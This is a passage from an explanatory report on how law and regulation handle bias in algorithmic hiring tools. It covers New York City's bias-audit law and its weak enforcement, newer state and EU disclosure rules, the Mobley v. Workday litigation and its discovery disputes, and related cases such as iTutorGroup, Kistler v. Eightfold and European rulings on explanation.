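Her other main argument is that a white applicant who sues would have to show that the employer's attention to race cost them the job, but there is no single correct model to compare with the one the employer used. Developers make many choices, some of them random, and removing one person from the training records can change the result for someone else. Some white applicants may also do better under the adjusted model.

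Kim thinks a tool can be unlawful even if race is kept out of the final score. A developer who looked for proxies to exclude Black applicants, for example, would be discriminating intentionally. She is unsure about programs that automatically remove facts until a gap disappears, and thinks an employer is safer if it can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data. More controversially, she argues that a tool may sometimes use race even when scoring applicants, if a fact predicts different things for different groups. The career gaps in the earlier table are an example involving sex.

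Jason Bent, another law professor, takes the opposite view of causation in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020). He argues that a court could remove the fairness constraint, rerun the model and see whether the applicant would have passed. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described a similar test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Kim's reply is stronger when an employer considers fairness from the start than when it adds a constraint to a finished model, because the original provides an obvious comparison. The records of a careful search could therefore help the employer defend itself against a Black applicant's lawsuit, but they could also help a white applicant sue.

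Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, also expect courts to treat many methods of narrowing gaps between groups as "algorithmic affirmative action". They and Bent look for ways to justify these methods under the Supreme Court's affirmative action rulings, but the Court has since ruled against race-conscious college admissions. Black and colleagues argue that the admissions case rested on a constitutional rule that does not directly bind private employers, and that choosing between two models does not decide any individual's application by race.

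The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than Bent, saying that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The office relies partly on a dissent for this claim. On this view, an employer that chose Model B over Model A because Model B accepted more Black applicants would break the law, even if neither model used race. The office also treats refusing an equally effective alternative as a sign of a discriminatory motive, so an employer that had both models might be accused of discrimination whichever it chose.

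Existing rulings give employers some freedom to adjust a tool. In Ricci, the Supreme Court allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to every group. Kim adds that the firefighters in Ricci had spent months preparing for a test the city had announced, whereas job applicants rarely rely on a particular scoring model. An employer is therefore in a stronger legal position if it changes a tool before using it than if it discards results afterwards. The pending Supreme Court case on race-neutral school admissions in Maryland could limit employers' freedom to make such changes.

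### What vendors do

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what vendors of hiring assessments had disclosed about building their tools and checking them for bias. Kim cites the study to show that a number of vendors advertise that they use group data when developing a tool but not when scoring applicants. This lets a vendor adjust its tool to narrow racial gaps and still say that the tool is never given an applicant's race.

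A vendor's checks during development cannot guarantee the result for each employer, as the racial disparities in some pymetrics positions show.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that financial institutions have a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that is largely absent in other fields. The quality of their searches for fairer models still varies widely. A few interviewees described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 or 2 per cent of the target performance. Others complained that regulators had never said exactly how to test for disparities.

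Employers that use a general-purpose language model have fewer options because they did not train it. For the most part, they can only change what they send the model, edit its internal activity if they can download it, or switch to another model.

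## What audit and disclosure laws have revealed

Hiring software is easier to inspect than a recruiter only if somebody keeps the records and examines them. In 2023 New York City became the first place to require employers to commission bias audits of hiring tools, so its law is the longest-running test of whether such inspection happens. The law has revealed little about discrimination so far. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18, and published audits often don't show how the tool treated the employer's own applicants.

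### What New York City requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses certain software in hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software and what the software assesses.

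The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad audit results, and that employers would then choose fairer tools. But Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that no law makes employers publish the same figures for their recruiters, so an applicant cannot tell whether a recruiter would have been fairer than the tool. Applicants can ask to be assessed without the tool, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

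The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 540 men and 460 women score above the median, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, about 60 will be men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67.

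Audits do not have to cover age or disability, so they could not have helped Derek Mobley with those parts of his claim. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The city took its racial categories from the EEO-1, a federal form the EEOC has proposed to end.

Local Law 144 sets no failing result for an audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The city also left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's code and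 training data.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

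About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the documents it requires. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have sent notices by email, hidden the audit deep in their website, or completed an audit but chosen not to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell whether these employers complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

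Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could give a plaintiff the group figures that rejected applicants normally lack. In the 13 distinct audit reports the students found, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have withheld their audits.

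### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because New York City keeps no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

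In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding because each audit contains many ratios. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of those sets of results, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. No low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

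Missing information makes even these figures doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios. To see how much that could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

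Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The audit leaves out those 50 and reports a ratio of 0.8 between the women's pass rate and the men's. If all 50 were women who failed, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women who passed, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 150 and the ratio would be 1.2.

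When the researchers did this for every audit that disclosed the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28 per cent.

The law allows audits to use invented test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated scores at random, and another audit used data that gave every group the same selection rate, so their results don't show how the tools treat applicants.

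Auditors can also combine records from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Because employers set different pass marks, an individual employer could reject far more women than the combined figures suggest.

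The audits also contained basic errors and omissions. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the city's definition, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor had chosen the wrong comparison group. The job was unclear in 62 per cent of the audits. Employers must commission a new audit each year they use a tool, but the researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to check whether a gap has grown.

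### How the city enforced the law

Local Law 144 does not let applicants sue. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it, mainly by responding to complaints, but an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

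The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not have caught a company that used a tool but published no audit.

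It is unclear how much the department can do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to start investigations, while the Comptroller concluded that it could look for violations itself but rarely did. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

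Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner since Zohran Mamdani became mayor. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach across the department's work. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Neither the tougher approach nor the study changes what an audit must contain or who decides whether an employer needs one.

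### An audit with access to the code

A team from Northeastern University had much better access when it examined the vendor pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics said it checked each new model for impact ratios below 0.8 and retrained it until it found one that passed. According to the team's summary, *Algorithm Audits*, the team inspected the source code mainly to find out whether the software followed this procedure, and concluded that it did.

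This was a useful check of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind, because a vendor could easily advertise a safeguard that its code did not contain. But a model can pass the test during development and still disadvantage a group among an employer's real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found racial gaps of this kind in some pymetrics positions. A test of impact ratios also cannot show whether people who do well in the company's games do well at work.

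Pymetrics funded the audit described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. These ties do not mean the findings were wrong. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow outside standards about what to examine, whereas Pymetrics' own description of its procedure largely determined what the Northeastern team tested. The research institute Brookings examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

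New York's law has a similar weakness. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no failing result in any audit that firm had published.

Outsiders can run some tests without a company's cooperation, as Castleman and colleagues did with general-purpose language models. But testing an employer's complete system would require permission or a court order.

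### What later laws make visible

To detect discrimination, an investigator needs stored data, information about applicants' race, sex and other traits, and access to the tool. Employers must also face some consequence for not cooperating. Later laws meet these conditions in different ways.

| Law | Applies from | What it makes visible | Who sees it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
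| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Impact ratios by race and sex | Anyone | City |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Data a tool used and produced | The parties to a discrimination case | Applicants and state |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | That the employer uses AI | Applicants and workers | Applicants and state |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | The tool's role in a rejection | The rejected applicant | Attorney general |
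| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2027 | The tool's name, purpose and data sources | Applicants and workers | Attorney general |
| European Union, AI Act | December 2027 | Technical records and training data | Regulators | Regulators |

California has the strongest American rule on keeping data from hiring tools. For four years, employers must keep the data a tool used or produced, along with any data used to develop or customise it for them. They must also keep records of applicants' race, sex and national origin, so a plaintiff's expert could calculate impact ratios for each job. But the rule does not require anyone to publish these records, and an applicant would normally have to bring a claim to obtain them. The rule may not cover the data a vendor used to build a product for all its customers.

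California's regulations also let a court consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer therefore takes a risk if it avoids testing for fear of finding a disparity, whereas under federal law, as Kim warned, not testing can be safer.

Illinois's HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment and to require notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, so applicants in Illinois do not depend on the federal government's view of disparate impact. But the amendment does not require an audit or make employers keep a tool's data, and an applicant who knows only that an employer uses AI still has to find evidence of a disparity.

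Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more demanding. It would have required employers to take care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each tool's impact. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect and dropped all three duties, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires that individuals be told what happened to them.

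An employer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct factual errors but not scores or predictions. Under these rules, an employer would have to tell an applicant in Mobley's position that software was involved, rather than leave him to infer it from a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

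The law also covers more advisory tools than New York's does. A score or ranking counts if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, even if the recruiter gave other things more weight. But the law exempts software that only summarises applications for a person to read, which could exclude some uses of language models.

A rejected applicant in Colorado can also request a review, if one is commercially reasonable, by a trained person who "does not default to the system output". Requiring reviewers not to default to the tool is sensible given how closely people followed biased recommendations in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment. The requirement will be hard to enforce, because the law does not specifically require employers to record how often reviewers disagree with the tool.

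None of this shows how other applicants fared. The Colorado General Assembly did not require audits, figures by group or published results. Employers must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably needed to show that they followed this law, such as a tool's version numbers. They can withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but the legislature's first-year budget for the work was $46,190, based on two-fifths of a full-time post. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law helps them by voiding contracts in which a vendor or employer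 passes on the cost of its own discrimination. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's January 2027 start.

Connecticut's rules are part of a wider law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants in writing, before making a decision, the tool's name and purpose, which personal data it will analyse and where the data came from, according to Ogletree Deakins. The rules cover technology that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to the law firm Proskauer. As in Colorado, applicants cannot sue over a missing notice. Shipman & Goodwin adds that employers cannot use the software as a defence to a discrimination complaint, and LexBlog reports that, as in California, a court may consider how well an employer tested for bias. Applicants could use the notices to identify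 which vendor to investigate, but the notices would not include other people's results.

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities more access than any of the American laws. As adopted in 2024, it requires the developers of hiring tools to examine their training data for possible bias and keep technical documentation for ten years. Developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if they have no adequate alternative. Regulators can inspect the documentation and the training data, and in some cases the source code. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

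European applicants will see much less than the regulators. They can ask an employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but they have no right to the training data or to other applicants' results. Developers can generally certify their own hiring tools without an outside auditor, and employers have to keep the automatic logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

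## What the lawsuits over hiring software have decided

Applicants have learned little from audits and notices about how hiring tools treat different groups, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. The best-known test of that power is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which began almost four years ago. The judge has ruled that a software vendor may be liable for discrimination and that thousands of applicants can pursue an age discrimination claim together, at least initially. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday has not had to release its bias tests or its customers' applicant data.

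### Whether a vendor can be liable

Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Anti-discrimination law mainly binds employers, and none of the jobs he had sought were at Workday. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it.

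In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it recruited candidates for employers, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. But she accepted that Workday might be its customers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies let its software do the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The federal statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer.

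Lin illustrated the limits of this theory with the example of an employer who sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The company that made the spreadsheet program would not be the employer's agent, because its product would only be carrying out the employer's own rule. Strydom (2026) concludes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that employers need to be able to explain which features they switched on and which criteria they set.

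The employer's role is harder to separate from the vendor's when the software uses a trained model. If a model learns from a company's existing staff to prefer younger people, the preference comes partly from the employer's past hiring and partly from the vendor's design. Lin has left the question of how to separate the two for a later stage of the case.

An employer can be liable for a tool's disparate impact whether or not the vendor is. The ruling in Mobley's case matters mainly because he would otherwise have had to sue each company that rejected him, and each could have replied that a single rejection did not prove discrimination.

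### Why one tool can support a group claim

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim as a collective action. People have to opt into a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally covers everyone in the group who does not opt out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard at this first stage is low. Mobley needed substantial allegations that one policy had affected everyone, and the only immediate result was that his lawyers could notify possible members.

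An applicant belongs to the group in the Workday lawsuit only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and the result fell short of a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that there was no single policy because each employer decides whether to use the AI features, and the effects could differ between employers. The women in Wal-Mart v. Dukes lost because thousands of managers had used their own judgement. In Mobley's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California identified the software itself as the common practice. It reasoned that the question of whether the software disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, so their claims "rise and fall together". The court also cited a passage in Dukes under which a biased test could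 support a class action for every applicant it might have harmed.

Lin added that a tool need not disadvantage older people at every employer, provided that the applicants can prove a net effect with statistics. Those statistics require care. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| Employer | Younger applicants recommended | Older applicants recommended | Impact ratio for older applicants |
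|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Both | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

The tool treats both age groups alike at each employer. The combined ratio is low only because most of the older people applied to the more selective employer. An expert therefore has to compare people who sought the same job before combining the results, which requires detailed records from many employers.

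Workday also objected that some applicants were unqualified for the jobs they sought. Lin replied that people who want a court to stop a discriminatory practice need only show that it denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply again. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers damages for each person.

Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered, so notices might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason to withhold notice. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers at Wiggins Childs. More than 15,000 applicants joined.

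### Whether the age law protects applicants

On 6 March 2026, the day before that deadline, Lin ruled on whether rejected applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. Title VII's ban on classifying people in harmful ways covers both employees and applicants. The matching sentence in the age statute mentions only employees, but it also protects "any individual" from losing job opportunities. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the provision does not cover applicants. Workday relied on those rulings and on Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the statute.

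Lin sided with the applicants. She noted that the Supreme Court had rejected arguments based on failed amendments, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). A 2017 ruling from her own district had favored the applicants' position. She also found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive, though courts no longer have to defer to federal agencies on what a statute means.

In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal her reading of the law, Law360 reported. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, could still reject that reading after a final judgment. The 15,000 applicants would then lose their federal age claims even if they had proved that the software was biased.

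The applicants may be able to rely on state law if their federal claims fail. In June 2026, Lin let them proceed under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although many of them live elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state. They had alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated its screening tools from its California headquarters. California law can hold an employer's agent directly responsible for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under the California statute unless its customers were.

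The June ruling also revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma who has survived cancer. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how the software could discriminate against such a person. The new version alleges that the tools use signs such as career gaps and medical leave. Workday challenged only the applicant's right to add this theory, so Lin did not decide whether it was convincing. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because she had not given permission to add it.

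### What discovery has produced

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand evidence from the other. The applicants have had mixed results:

| Evidence sought | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Workday supplied one in October 2025 | It shows whom the applicants can ask for records |
| Workday's tests for bias | Workday can withhold them | Lawyer-client privilege |
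| Customers' applicant data | Workday does not have to produce it | The data belong to the customers |
| Workday's own workforce reports | Workday must produce them | It uses the same AI tools as its customers |

Some of the delay was the fault of the applicants' lawyers. In January 2026, two days before a major deadline, Judge Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had had the customer list since October but had not demanded records from any employer, and they had apparently left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months. Lin questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people and suggested that they bring in other lawyers.

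Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the main disputes on 29 May 2026. She treated Workday's bias tests as privileged because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had publicly said in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

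Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise other companies to have their lawyers direct such tests. That could encourage companies to test, because they would have less to fear from a bad result, but it would also keep the most useful evidence from applicants. A company that wanted to cite its good results in court would probably have to disclose them, since judges seldom let one side rely on evidence that the other side cannot examine.

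Beeler refused the request for customers' data because Workday's contracts say that each customer owns its own content. The applicants pointed to a clause that lets Workday release data under a court order, but she held that the clause did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Lin then asked for a new review of whether Workday possessed the data because they are stored on its servers. Strydom reports that the July ruling found it did not, because each customer's data are in a separate, password-protected account that Workday may not freely open.

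The applicants can still demand the records from employers, but some of the companies they approached had replied that Workday should supply the data. Beeler could only encourage everyone to cooperate. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that when contracts protect a vendor in this way, the vendor's customers may have to answer the demands.

Neither of Beeler's refusals rested on trade secrets, the ground that critics of screening tools had expected vendors to plead. American courts often let the other side's lawyers and experts see trade secrets on condition that they tell nobody else. Privilege is a stronger barrier because it generally prevents them from seeing a document at all.

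None of the disputes Beeler resolved concerned rerunning a tool on altered applications, as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. An expert could invent the applicants for that test, so it would not require customers' records, but it could not show how the tool had affected real applicants.

### The motions set for March 2027

On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

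Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age collective. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. It also says the three disputed features have too little in common to count as one practice. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might contact. Two companies built them using different data, because Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

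This is a serious objection to the theory that the applicants all faced one common tool. If the features work differently, proving that one disadvantages older people would provide little evidence about the others. Lin could respond by allowing a separate group for each feature. The applicants would then have to show which feature each person encountered, and that information may be only in employers' records.

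The other main point in Workday's filing is that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025, Lin had suggested that graduation years could stand in for age. If Workday's account is right, the applicants have not yet produced the central evidence for an age claim, a comparison of how the tools treated older and younger people. They may have stronger figures on race or sex, which could support the other proposed classes.

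Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in Workday's favour. The 2024 figures imply about 13 applications for every job offer, so most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing from either group of employers, even if the software made their chances considerably worse. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants advanced in each group.

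Lin will apply a stricter test in March than in 2025, looking at evidence as well as allegations. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but few could afford the experts and records needed. If she keeps it together, the applicants will still have to prove a disparity and its cause, and Workday can defend its tools as a reasonable way to choose among applicants.

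### An explicit age limit

Proof was much easier in EEOC v. iTutorGroup. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants.

The evidence came from an applicant who gave her real date of birth and was rejected at once. She applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. Her test, a counterfactual query done by hand, worked because the form asked for her age and the program applied a fixed rule to it.

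iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegations. Commentators often describe the case as the first settlement over AI hiring bias, but an age limit is a simple filter that involves no learning from data. The EEOC could also allege disparate treatment, because a rule that names an age shows its purpose. Mobley could not repeat the experiment so easily, because a trained model may infer age from several details at once.

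### Suing for disclosure

The plaintiffs in Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in California in January 2026, do not have to prove bias. Erin Kistler and another applicant allege that Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, gathered their personal information from unverified outside sources and used it to rank their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. They rely on consumer-reporting law, chiefly the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed to regulate the files that credit bureaus and background-check firms keep on people.

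If Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports, applicants can ask to see their files and dispute errors. Employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. An applicant could enforce these rights without statistics about other applicants, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation even if the applicant cannot prove a financial loss.

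The main dispute is whether a software vendor resembles a credit bureau. The Act covers firms that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold has said that it does not scrape social media and uses data that applicants or its customers provide, so it could argue that it only helps employers read their own files. In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that treated some algorithmic scores of workers as consumer reports, but withdrew it the following year. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the lawsuit as testing this question in October.

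If Kistler won, applicants would get some of what Mobley lacked when he sued, including confirmation that software had scored them and a chance to correct the software's information about them. They would still not get other people's scores, which they would need for a disparate impact claim.

### Two European rulings

A court in Bologna found that an algorithm was discriminatory, although the court never learned exactly how it worked. The food delivery company Deliveroo had ranked its Italian riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at busy times. Higher-ranked riders could choose their next shifts first. A rider who cancelled late could lose points whether the reason was a strike, an illness or a change of mind.

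Trade unions sued, and in December 2020 the court ruled that Deliveroo's system discriminated indirectly against riders who went on strike. Under European law, claimants who establish facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the company. Deliveroo did not explain in detail how its algorithm calculated the rankings, and the court counted this against the company. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, though the company had already stopped using the system. Deliveroo was ranking people who already worked for it, but European discrimination law applies a similar burden of proof to hiring. In Mobley's case, by contrast, missing records have so far mostly hurt the applicants.

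The EU's Court of Justice strengthened individuals' right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the firm had used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is much the same information a counterfactual query gives.

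The Court also ruled that a company cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The ruling interprets Europe's general data protection law, so it can apply to job applicants when software makes the decision. In 2023 the Court had held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily.

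This right concerns a person's own data. In Meister (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant was not entitled to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that an employer's refusal to provide any information at all can count towards a presumption of discrimination.
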